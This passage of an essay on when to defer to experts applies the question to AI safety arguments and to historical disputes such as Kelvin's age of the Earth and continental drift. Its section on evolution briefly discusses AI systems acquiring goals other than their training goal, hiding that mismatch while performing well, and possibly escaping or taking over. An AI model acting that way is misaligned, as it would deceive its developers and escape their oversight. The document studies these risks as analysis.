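Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle always holds and gives a qualified defence of going by how many experts hold each view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his main example, in which several sensible people believe a weather forecast only because a certain meteorologist made it. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, and they would not have followed just anyone. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the meteorologist is reliable, and so that the forecast is right.

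Coady's point holds when the novice is unsure how good the expert is. Suppose the novice thinks X is equally likely to be a real expert, with the reliability above, or a fraud who guesses. X's opinion then raises the novice's credence from 50% to only 65%. If a shrewd judge of experts follows X, and this convinces the novice that X is 90% likely to be genuine, the credence rises to 77%. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because a good judge of experts is more likely to follow X when X is right.

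The gain is limited, however. Even if a million followers proved that X was genuine, the novice's credence could not exceed 80%, the figure for one reliable expert. Alves and Posselt describe a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Zach Barnett, in which a thousand and one analysts test a pizza for gluten with one method and a single analyst uses another. Each method is 95% reliable, everyone applies it perfectly, and the two results conflict. The thousand extra analysts add nothing, because they only repeat the first method's result. So when a whole field doubts a claim about AI, it helps to know how many of its members have looked into the claim and how many are trusting a colleague who did.

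### Does it take an expert to recognise one?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices cannot use Goldman's criteria in the cases where they most need them. He accepts that the criteria identify real signs of expertise, but objects that reading those signs correctly takes much of the knowledge that novices lack.

Independence is his best example. Scientists have to rely on one another. They use colleagues' measurements without repeating them, and a biologist may drop a hypothesis because it conflicts with evolutionary theory, which the biologist has accepted partly on trust. Critics of climate science often say that its consensus is groupthink, and Goldman's formula shows why that would matter if it were true. But the healthy amount of reliance differs from field to field, and only someone who knows the field well can tell when it has gone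 too far.

Levy makes similar objections to the other criteria. Well-prepared debaters will seem more convincing than real experts who are not skilled debaters. Sceptics accuse climate scientists of having financial motives too, and scientists do depend on grants. People may also disagree about whether a past prediction came true. Levy thinks that when a track record is clear enough for anyone to read, the dispute has usually already ended.

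Levy concludes that people use the criteria for judging experts to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the experts they employ, and someone who trusts a television channel that rejects climate science will trust the experts it invites. Both are checking credentials, and more careful checking would not help the viewer who started from a bad source. Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement on another field. Levy considers a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts at least as unreliable as such a trespasser. He would rather change people's surroundings, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than teach them to judge experts.

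Many people in AI safety are not novices in Levy's sense. They may have degrees in physics or computer science and be able to read a technical paper in another field, even if they could not have written it. Levy notes in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, since a person can start from what the rival experts agree on. A trained outsider can also redo a calculation, check whether five papers used the same data, and judge whether a reply answers the objection.

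Some public track records also go unchecked for years. Six years passed, for example, before Barnett checked Yudkowsky's account of Japan's recovery. Levy's claim that people will already have used any clear record is therefore too strong, at least for subjects that few people follow closely.

His argument still applies to knowledge that specialists do not write down. A physicist who reads virology papers may not know which laboratory methods often fail, or which ideas virologists tried and quietly dropped. Training can even make things worse, because someone who can follow every step of a paper may feel more certain than someone who knows they are lost. Trained outsiders are better at finding a specific mistake, such as a wrong figure or a missing reply, than at judging whether a whole field has been careful enough. They can show a suspected mistake to a specialist, as Lewis recommends,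 but they have little to show anyone if they only sense groupthink in the field, and Levy's case for ignoring such impressions is strong.

### Where experts learn to be right

Outsiders can also ask whether anyone could become good at the kind of judgement in dispute. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) compares what two psychologists had learned about this. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

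"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop skilled intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough for some signs to reliably indicate what will happen next, and if they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because the infection has early symptoms and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock-pickers have no such signs to learn from, since share prices already reflect any useful public information.

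Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their reliability. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein advise judging reliability by looking at the task and at the person's opportunities to learn it.

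The same profession can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist James Shanteau listed astronomers, test pilots, physicists and livestock judges among those who show real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors judge hard figures such as unpaid bills better than signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal.

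The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts who get little clear feedback, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Many of his questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average, the experts scored worse than if they had given each answer a one-in-three chance, and they did hardly better on their own subjects than on others. Tetlock later wrote that they beat chance most easily on forecasts one year ahead, and that their accuracy approached chance at three to five years.

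In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. That is a little harsh, because the people who matched the specialists were mostly experts in other fields, and undergraduates who had read short briefings did worse than both groups. General knowledge seems to have helped, while specialist knowledge added almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because large historical events depend on accidents that nobody can foresee, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao all being born male.

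If experts do poorly at a task, an outsider probably will too. The best alternative may be a simple formula or a historical average. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in 65.

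These conditions apply to intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Scientists also calculate and run experiments, and other people can check the steps. Astronomers have had no feedback on the eclipse of 2130, but the equations they use have correctly predicted many earlier eclipses. Experts can therefore be reliable about a distant event if well-tested laws connect it to events they have already seen.

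### Chemistry, virology and economics, claim by claim

Chemists, virologists and economists make some claims that they can test within weeks and others that they may never be able to test. Arguments about advanced AI depend on claims like the most uncertain one for each field in the table.

| Field | Claim | When an error would show up | How clear it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Mixing these compounds will produce a certain substance | Hours or days | Very clear, because instruments can identify the product |
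| Chemistry | A new plastic will last 30 years outdoors | Decades, or months in tests that speed up ageing | Fairly clear, if the faster tests imitate real wear |
| Chemistry | Nobody can build a certain kind of molecular machine | Perhaps never | One working machine would refute it, but failed attempts would not prove it |
| Virology | A mutation helps a virus enter human cells | Days or weeks | Clear in the laboratory, less so for whole people |
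| Virology | A new variant will spread faster than the old one | Weeks or months | Fairly clear, although immunity and behaviour also affect the result |
| Virology | Someone will cause a pandemic with an engineered virus within 20 years | Up to 20 years | Unclear, because one event or none says little about whether the probability was right |
| Economics | Inflation will be 3% next year | About a year | Clear, because statistical offices publish the figure |
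| Economics | A policy raised a country's output | Years | Often disputed, because nobody sees what would have happened without it |
| Economics | A technology unlike any before will speed up growth tenfold | Decades | Clear if it happens, but there are no earlier cases to learn from |

Economists can remain divided about a policy long after it takes effect, as they did over the Bank of Japan's. Even death counts do not always settle such disputes. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, and other research showing that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions. Researchers have not reconciled these findings.

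Experts also differ in what they can rely on when they have no feedback. A chemist assessing a machine that hasn't been built can use laws about atoms and bonds that have passed many tests, although applying them to something so complicated may introduce new errors. A virologist knows a lot about what a virus would need to spread, but has no similar laws for predicting whether anyone will try to make one. An economist's models of growth are based mainly on the past few centuries, when people did nearly all the research and most of the work. If AI systems took over both, the economist would have to judge which of the old patterns would continue without having seen a case in which they stopped.

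## When does a question about AI fall within another field's expertise?

An outsider who has found a reliable expert still needs to know which questions that expert can answer. A virologist knows what helps a virus spread, but whether an AI could guide an amateur through making a virus also depends on what AI systems can do, which most virologists have never studied. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) tried to work out where an expert's authority ends and how people should respond when they find they have gone beyond their own expertise.

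### Evidence and skill

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, so a field can be far narrower than a university discipline. An expert in the field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A job title doesn't guarantee that someone has either. Experts can also be wrong, as Isaac Newton was in many of his views even though he was an expert on the physics of his day.

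A hybridized question, such as what killed the dinosaurs, needs evidence or skills from several fields. Some questions become hybridized after people have worked on them for years. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly by analysing concepts and inventing imaginary cases. Neuroscientists then reported unconscious brain activity that seemed to come before free choices, and other researchers tested what influences people's judgements about the imaginary cases. A philosopher who knew the earlier work but ignored these findings could fall out of date. Economists who forecast growth may now be in a similar position, because growth depends partly on how much of the world's work AI systems can take over.

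People can lack the expertise to answer a hybridized question in three ways. One such question is whether an AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A computer scientist who knows no biology lacks both the evidence and the skills of virology. A bacteriologist may have most of the skills but not have read the research on viruses. A programmer who has read hundreds of virology papers may have the evidence but be unable to tell which results another laboratory could reproduce.

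Ballantyne argues that noticing such a gap is a reason to be less confident. The gap is evidence that the person formed the belief unreliably, though not evidence against the belief itself. He contrasts this with a mechanic who can test for an engine fault in five minutes or in several hours. The mechanic can skip the long test if the short one has proved reliable. Someone who uses one field's methods on a hybridized question has no such assurance, because they already know that the question requires other fields' methods too. Ballantyne does not say how much confidence they should lose.

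### Why the usual defences rarely work

A trespasser could stay confident if they had good reason to think that expertise in the other field would not change their answer. Ballantyne considers three defences of this kind and thinks people are rarely entitled to any of them.

Some trespassers say the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne himself dismisses astrology on these grounds without having mastered its techniques. But calling a field worthless is much easier than knowing that it is. To know it, a person must either trust someone who understands the field or learn it, and anyone who learns it is no longer trespassing. Many philosophers from distant specialities have told Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, that one of its best-known problems was a waste of time.

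Other trespassers say that their evidence settles the question, but then they have to explain why informed people are still arguing about it. If the explanation is that nobody else has seen the evidence, they can show it to the specialists, as Lewis recommends.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over from one field to another. This will appeal to many people in AI safety, who trained in mathematics or computer science and think of good reasoning as a general skill. Psychologists have studied such transfer for over a century. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Some first learned how water bends light, and when the target's depth changed, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again.

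The two tasks in that experiment were almost identical, and transfer often fails when tasks differ more. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar sums on paper in a classroom. Skills can also transfer when they should not. Experimenters asked pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters of the pupils gave a number.

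A 1991 study by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg is closer to the case of a trained outsider. He gave historians and school students conflicting documents about a battle of the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other subjects handled the documents better than the students but worse than specialists in American history. A physicist reading biology may likewise do better than most people but worse than a biologist.

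Ballantyne adds that trespassers usually have no track record in the new field to show that their skills have transferred. General advice such as "consider other explanations" is also of little use to people who don't know what those explanations are. Even when skills do transfer, the trespasser still lacks the field's evidence. The experiments support his pessimism less than he suggests. Most of them tested children or used short puzzles, so they provide little evidence about what an able scientist could learn from two years of reading in another subject.

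He leaves trespassers several honest options. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. They can make conditional claims, for example that an AI could build a certain machine if chemists are right that the machine would work. Or they can put their answer to a colleague from the other field, whose agreement entitles them to hold it. He doesn't object to people investigating whatever they like, as long as they don't become confident too soon.

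### Neighbours and squatters

The philosopher Jamie Watson thinks people have good reason to cross the boundaries between fields more often than Ballantyne allows. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, but the haematologist in charge of the patient rejects the idea because the patient cannot absorb enough food to qualify for one. The haematologist is not a cancer specialist, but knows a good deal about medicine and is considering the patient's whole condition. Watson calls such cases "epistemic neighborliness". Expertise comes in degrees, and training in one field brings some competence in the fields that overlap with it. A hospital lawyer who helped write the policy on brain death can speak with authority about the criteria for it, but not about the settings on a ventilator.

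Watson's evidence comes largely from medicine, where studies have found that working in mixed teams cuts errors by around 20%. Watson also cites InnoCentive, which posted online 21 problems that chemists at its parent company, Eli Lilly, had failed to solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents, solved just over a third of them. In both settings, people soon find out who was right because they can see whether the patient recovers or the reaction works. People in AI safety and biologists share few projects that give such quick feedback. Watson accepts that Ballantyne's rights of way suit fields that are only weakly related.

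Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they argue that an outsider must also know whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious about dissenting. People learn this through long experience in a field, so outsiders almost always lack it.

The economics writer Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never says who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. Ballantyne's examples of trespassers include the biologist Richard Dawkins, for his writing on religion. Smith replies that religion has been Dawkins's main subject for at least a decade, and asks why it should belong to philosophers of religion. Communities of experts mostly certify one another, so a group can claim authority over a subject without knowing much about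 it. Smith accuses string theorists of this, for repeatedly promising tests of their theory that never came, and also "freshwater" macroeconomists, whose models he thinks bore little resemblance to real economies and led to bad advice during the financial crisis.

Smith himself says that the people who exposed these groups came mostly from neighbouring fields, which fits Watson's picture better than the idea that any outsider may weigh in. He also cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. That is a good reason to collect outsiders' ideas, but someone who knows the subject still needs to test them.

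Smith thinks cranks are fairly easy to spot in chemistry, because real chemists can make things happen and tell other people how to repeat them. His objection therefore gives little support to anyone who wants to dismiss chemists. It applies better to groups that forecast the effects of future AI, which have few results to show so far. The Existential Risk Observatory claimed human extinction as its own subject when it told RAND that this was "precisely our expertise". By Ballantyne's definition, such a claim depends on evidence and skill, not just years spent on the subject.

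### Experts from other fields trespass on AI too

Suppose a virologist says that AI could never help a terrorist make a virus, because the laboratory work is too hard. The virologist is an expert on how hard the work is, but how much an AI could reduce that difficulty is partly a question about AI. The answer may change with each new model, so a virologist who tried a chatbot two years ago has outdated evidence. In a similar example from Levy, someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve usually cannot judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

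*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses do not avoid trespassing on other fields just by saying that they are not speaking as experts on a particular point. Newspaper readers may also give a famous biologist's opinion of AI too much weight, even if the biologist adds a disclaimer. Anyone who rejects an AI researcher's views on viruses because the researcher lacks training in virology should apply the same standard to virologists' views on AI.

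Some questions are so new that no field has settled them. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields should nearly always defer on matters such as vaccination, but that their responsibilities were different when the coronavirus appeared. Conduct that would be irresponsible on vaccination could even have been a duty then. Advanced AI is also new, but the chemistry and biology it would have to work with are not. People can therefore defer on the old parts of a question about AI and still think for themselves about the new parts.

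### Splitting a question into parts

Two examples in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, both of which Lewis credits to Drexler, show why this helps. In one, someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones are on the way. Lewis imagines that specialists in explosives would have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have said yes. The rule "believe the experts" doesn't help until one knows which experts to ask. Lewis suggests checking whether either group changed its mind after talking to the other, and how third parties with access to both acted. The American and German governments acted as though the physicists were right.

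The conflict disappears if we split the question in two. Explosives experts could say whether a chemical explosive could be thousands of times as powerful as TNT. None could, because rearranging the bonds between atoms releases only a limited amount of energy. Nuclear physicists could say whether some other process would release more, and they knew that splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

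Lewis's other example is about astronomers who thought space travel was impossible, while early rocket scientists thought it was feasible. The two groups agreed on the acceleration that a rocket would need. They disagreed about whether anyone could produce it, and astronomers had no expertise in that. Some simple arithmetic shows where the boundary lies. An astronomer can calculate that a spacecraft needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth. If the rocket's exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, and if we ignore air resistance and the time the engines take to burn their fuel, then:

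starting mass ÷ final mass = *e*^(11.2 ÷ 3) ≈ 42

Nearly 98% of the rocket's mass must therefore be fuel. Only an engineer can say whether anyone could build such a rocket, perhaps by having it drop its empty tanks as it climbs.

Deferring to experts on one part of a question can limit the answer to the whole. If a route to disaster needs a machine that chemists think has a 5% chance of being possible, that route cannot be more than 5% likely, whatever one believes about AI. This limit holds only if the chemists were considering the same question. If they had in mind only what human engineers could build, their estimate may not apply to an AI that is much better at design.

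How a question is divided into parts can also bias the result. Lewis imagines a Christian who agrees with scientists that Jesus is unlikely to have risen from the dead by natural means, but says that the real question is whether he rose by supernatural means, and that philosophers of religion are the experts on this. Someone arguing about AI could avoid any inconvenient field in the same way, by insisting that a superintelligence would find some method the field has never considered. Sometimes the parts are themselves hybridized. Ballantyne points out that the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism now involves experiments on people's intuitions as well as philosophy.

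### Does human evolution show that AI will have the wrong goals?

One of the best-known arguments in AI safety begins with a claim about biology. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, sets out the argument and then disputes it. Evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence. It selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans do not try to spread them as widely as possible. An AI may therefore also end up with goals that differ from the one its developers trained it on. Different people have studied each of these four claims.

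| Claim | Who has studied it |
|---|---|
| Natural selection makes organisms look as if they were designed to spread their genes | Evolutionary biologists |
| Humans do not pursue that goal | Evolutionary biologists, anthropologists and psychologists |
| Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter | Few people, because it takes knowledge of both biology and machine learning |
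| A trained AI may pursue something other than its training goal | Machine-learning researchers |

Biologists call the quantity in the first claim inclusive fitness. It combines an organism's effect on its own reproduction with its effect on that of its relatives, weighting each relative by how closely related they are. Selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if this lets a sibling have more than two extra.

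Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, report that most biologists interested in design have agreed for decades that organisms act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. This is only an approximation. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, population geneticists have shown that selection can lower average fitness, for example when the value of a trait depends on how common it is.

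Biologists are still arguing about the right definition. Fromhage and colleagues want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that also counts the help and harm an individual receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the new measure alone cannot predict the direction of selection. The argument about AI does not depend on which side is right, because people do not consciously pursue either quantity. An outsider can accept the first claim on the biologists' word, provided they keep the "as if". Unlike evolution, which has no goal that anyone wrote down, AI training uses a measure that developers choose.

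The second claim could be about what people want or about what they achieve. On what people want, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of craving ice cream, which persists even when it harms people. Soares made the same point in *humans aren't fitness maximizers* by asking readers whether they would agree to die if something else then used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible, which hardly anyone would.

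The main evidence about what people achieve is that over the past 200 years, people in very different societies have begun limiting their families to about two children or fewer. Small families could still spread more genes in the long run if their children did well enough to leave more descendants. Colleran (2016) reviewed the evolutionary research in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* and found no evidence that this happens. She wrote that low fertility in rich countries cannot count as maximizing fitness.

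*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, draws the opposite lesson from the human record. Intelligence has made humans enormously numerous, which is a great success in evolutionary terms. Cannell adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of some that died out. He and Soares can both be right, because Cannell is judging success by population while Soares is asking what humans want. Soares's question matters more for AI safety, since an AI with the wrong goals might perform well for a long time before the difference showed.

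Biologists agree that modern humans do not maximize fitness, but they disagree about why. AI safety writers usually explain it as a mismatch, in which humans evolved to want sex and status but contraception has since separated sex from reproduction. Colleran writes that many evolutionary psychologists accept this explanation, but that almost no theoretical work on fertility decline takes this perspective. Behavioural ecologists look instead at the rising cost of raising a child who can compete in a modern economy. Researchers who study cultural evolution think people copy the small families of high-status people.

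The cause matters for the comparison with AI. If mismatch is the explanation, the danger is that an AI will behave differently in situations unlike its training. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* gives the mismatch explanation some support, since studies of small-scale societies have often, though far from always, found that wealth and status increased fertility. If copying is the explanation, the closer parallel would be AI systems that pick up goals from one another. An outsider who defers to biologists can therefore be confident that humans do not maximize fitness, but should be much less confident about which warning about AI to draw from that.

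### From evolution to machine learning

Training an AI and evolving a species both keep small changes that improve a score. The likeness may be closer than most people assume. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) derives several standard training methods from evolutionary principles, including stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. But processes with similar equations can still act on different things. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith noted that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values, whereas training adjusts the network itself. He added that culture also shapes how human populations change, and that nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to an AI's future chance to escape or take over.

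A comment on LessWrong, *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, instead compares evolution to the whole field of AI research, which designs the training, and a person's lifetime learning to the training itself. On this comparison, humans show two gaps, one between their values and their genetic fitness, and another between their values and the rewards their brains learn from. The commenter expects AI systems to have both, but thinks the gap between what an AI values and what its makers intended will probably be much smaller than the gap between human values and fitness. Carlsmith gave one reason for hope in his earlier report, which is that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce particular goals.

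Even if the analogy between evolution and training were perfect, it would be a single case. Suppose someone thought the rate at which this kind of process produces minds with the wrong goals was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. They would put the chance of wrong goals in the next case at one half. After seeing one such mind, they would raise it to two thirds by Laplace's rule of succession. Evolution and training differ, so the change should be smaller than that.

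Machine-learning researchers have a more direct reason to expect a mismatch between a network's objective and its training goal. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls human evolution a "famous example" of this problem but does not rely on it for the explanation. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs may learn that white animals are dogs, if that works on its training pictures. A more capable network may plan towards an objective of its own, and nothing guarantees that this objective matches the training goal, because the two only have to agree on the training data. This is a reason to think a mismatch is possible, but it does not show how often one will occur.

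Some machine learning researchers are not convinced that this would lead to catastrophe. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote that earlier arguments relied on fragile mechanisms such as flaws in training. He argued instead that if AI systems vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they spread, natural selection will act on them directly and favour selfish behaviour. Evolutionary biologists would have more authority over this argument than over the analogy, because it applies their theory to AI systems. They could say, for example, whether selection would be strong enough to matter if humans decided which systems to copy.

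Biologists' expertise covers the facts about humans, but not what goals a trained network acquires. Researchers can train networks, change the training and test what the networks have learned, so the results of those experiments should count for more on this question than evidence about humans or other apes.

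## How often have outsiders been right against a field's consensus?

Some outsiders who trusted their own reasoning over a field's consensus were right, and others, some just as brilliant, were wrong. People who reject a consensus often cite the ones who were right. Challengers largely won three of the six well-known disputes considered here. These cases help explain why some challenges succeed, but they can't show how many do.

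### Lord Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Most geologists of the early nineteenth century set no limit on the Earth's age. They explained mountains and valleys by slow processes that could have taken any length of time. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, objected that a planet steadily losing heat cannot have existed forever. He thought he could calculate when the Earth had started to cool.

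In American Scientist (2007), the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter reconstructed his method. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot ball with a cool surface. Heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far through rock, so the cool outer layer thickens ever more slowly, and the temperature rises less steeply with depth as the planet ages. Let *T* be the starting temperature, *G* the rise in temperature per metre of depth near the surface today, and *κ* a measure of how quickly heat spreads through rock. Then:

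age = *T*² ÷ (π*κG*²)

Kelvin used experiments on melting rock to set *T* at 3,900°C, and he took *G* to be 36°C per kilometre. With *κ* at about 1.2 millionths of a square metre per second, the formula gives roughly 100 million years. Halving *G* would quadruple the age, and Kelvin allowed for an age between 24 million and 400 million years. He also calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than 100 million years on the energy released when it formed, which seemed to support his result for the Earth. He later cut his estimate for the Earth to about 20 million years.

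England, Molnar and Richter report in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* that Kelvin held to a low figure for the Earth's age for over 50 years, while geologists almost unanimously opposed it. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that geological history might have lasted 10 billion years. Ramsay also said he could no more judge the physicists' reasons than Kelvin could judge the geologists'. Kelvin answered that Ramsay could understand the physics perfectly well if he tried.

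In 1895 John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, accepted the arithmetic behind Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. If the deep rock flows, even very slowly, it carries heat upwards and keeps the outer layer warm. Perry calculated that a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed fluid would fit the measured temperatures at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. In his reply, printed in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin argued against a different suggestion of Perry's, that rock conducts heat better when it is hot.

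Radioactive dating settled the dispute. In 1907, about 45 years after Kelvin's main calculation, the chemist Bertram Boltwood used the decay of uranium into lead to date rocks at 400 million to 2.2 billion years old. The modern figure for the Earth is 4.54 billion. An article in American Scientist shows that including the heat from radioactivity would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer, although many people believe he went wrong because he did not know about it. In 100 million years, conduction can bring up heat only from the outer 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust.

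An outsider can be right that a field reasons badly and still get the answer wrong, as Kelvin did with the age of the Earth. His estimate was off by a factor of 45, but he improved geology. By 1900 geologists accepted that the Earth had a finite age and that they should try to calculate it, although their figures were often worse than his.

### Alfred Wegener and the moving continents

Wegener had a doctorate in astronomy and worked as a meteorologist and polar explorer. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) describes how he combined evidence that specialists had kept separate. The coasts of Brazil and Africa fit together, and so do some rock formations on either side of the Atlantic. Glaciers had left traces in parts of Africa and India that are now far too warm for them.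 Fossils of the same species had been found on continents thousands of miles apart.

Most geologists believed that continents stayed where they were. They explained matching fossils on separate continents by land bridges that had since sunk, though the fossils were the only evidence for the bridges. But Wegener's critics were right to reject his mechanism. He thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, and the US Geological Survey's *Historical perspective* credits the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys with showing that this would have broken them up. Wegener also relied on measurements that had Greenland moving away from Europe at 10 metres a year, while continents actually move 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year.

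The historian Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that American geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift because of commitments they had made earlier. They distrusted scientists who started from a grand theory and then looked for evidence, and drift contradicted a model of the crust that had worked well in the United States. It also threatened their rule that the present is the key to the past. Oreskes calls false the standard explanation that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a good mechanism. By the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents in the mantle carry the continents along, which is close to the modern view. Many geologists read him, but American opposition did not soften. *American Intransigence* also argues that the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists did not justify rejecting every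 form of drift.

Some accounts add that geologists resented a meteorologist's intrusion. *Plate tectonics* disputes this, noting that Wegener's work in geophysics was widely respected and that *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary. But at least one leading scientist, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, did appeal to expertise. In a 1943 passage quoted in The Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019), he wrote that nearly all palaeontologists thought the fossils counted against continental drift, and that this should perhaps have ended the discussion. He called it "almost unique in scientific history" for people without competence in a field to reject its nearly unanimous verdict. Simpson applied something close to Lewis's rule and reached the wrong answer.

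The decisive evidence came from the sea floor, much of it collected with money from the US Navy. Harry Hess and Robert Dietz suggested in the early 1960s that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and pushes the older floor aside. Cooling rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, so the floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. If each side moved at 2 centimetres a year, the 780,000 years since the last reversal would have left a strip about 16 kilometres wide on each. Researchers confirmed the pattern by 1966, and nearly all geologists accepted moving plates by 1970, almost 60 years after Wegener's first article.

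### Luis and Walter Alvarez and the dinosaurs

Luis Alvarez was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, but his son Walter was a geologist, so only part of their team came from outside the field. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they studied a thin layer of clay laid down about 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. They hoped to work out how long the clay had taken to form by measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives at a slow, steady rate in dust from space. In Italy, the clay contained about 30 times as much iridium as the rock on either side, and in Denmark about 160 times as much.

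In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight and stop plants growing. They estimated its size from the iridium. About 8 billionths of a gram under each square centimetre of the Earth's surface adds up to roughly 40,000 tonnes. Stony meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per tonne, so 40,000 tonnes of iridium would come from about 80 billion tonnes of asteroid. If only about a fifth of the asteroid's material spread around the world, the asteroid weighed some 370 billion tonnes and was about 7 kilometres across. Three other methods gave figures of the same order.

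Most palaeontologists thought the dinosaurs had declined gradually, and geologists had spent more than a century replacing catastrophes with slow processes in their explanations of the Earth's history. In Montana, collectors had found no dinosaur bones in the last few metres of rock below the clay, which suggested that the animals had died out before any impact. But when fossils are rare, a sudden extinction looks gradual. If a species leaves one findable fossil every three metres on average, its last known fossil has a 72% chance of lying more than a metre below the level where the species died out. Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out this effect in 1982, and later searches found fossils of some groups much closer to the clay.

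Other researchers found grains of quartz in the clay that only an enormous shock could have deformed, and in 1991 a team identified a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico. A review by 41 scientists in 2010 concluded that the impact had triggered the extinction. Some geologists still think huge volcanic eruptions in India played a large part in the extinction, so the Alvarezes' claim that an asteroid struck is better established than their claim that it alone killed the dinosaurs.

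### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

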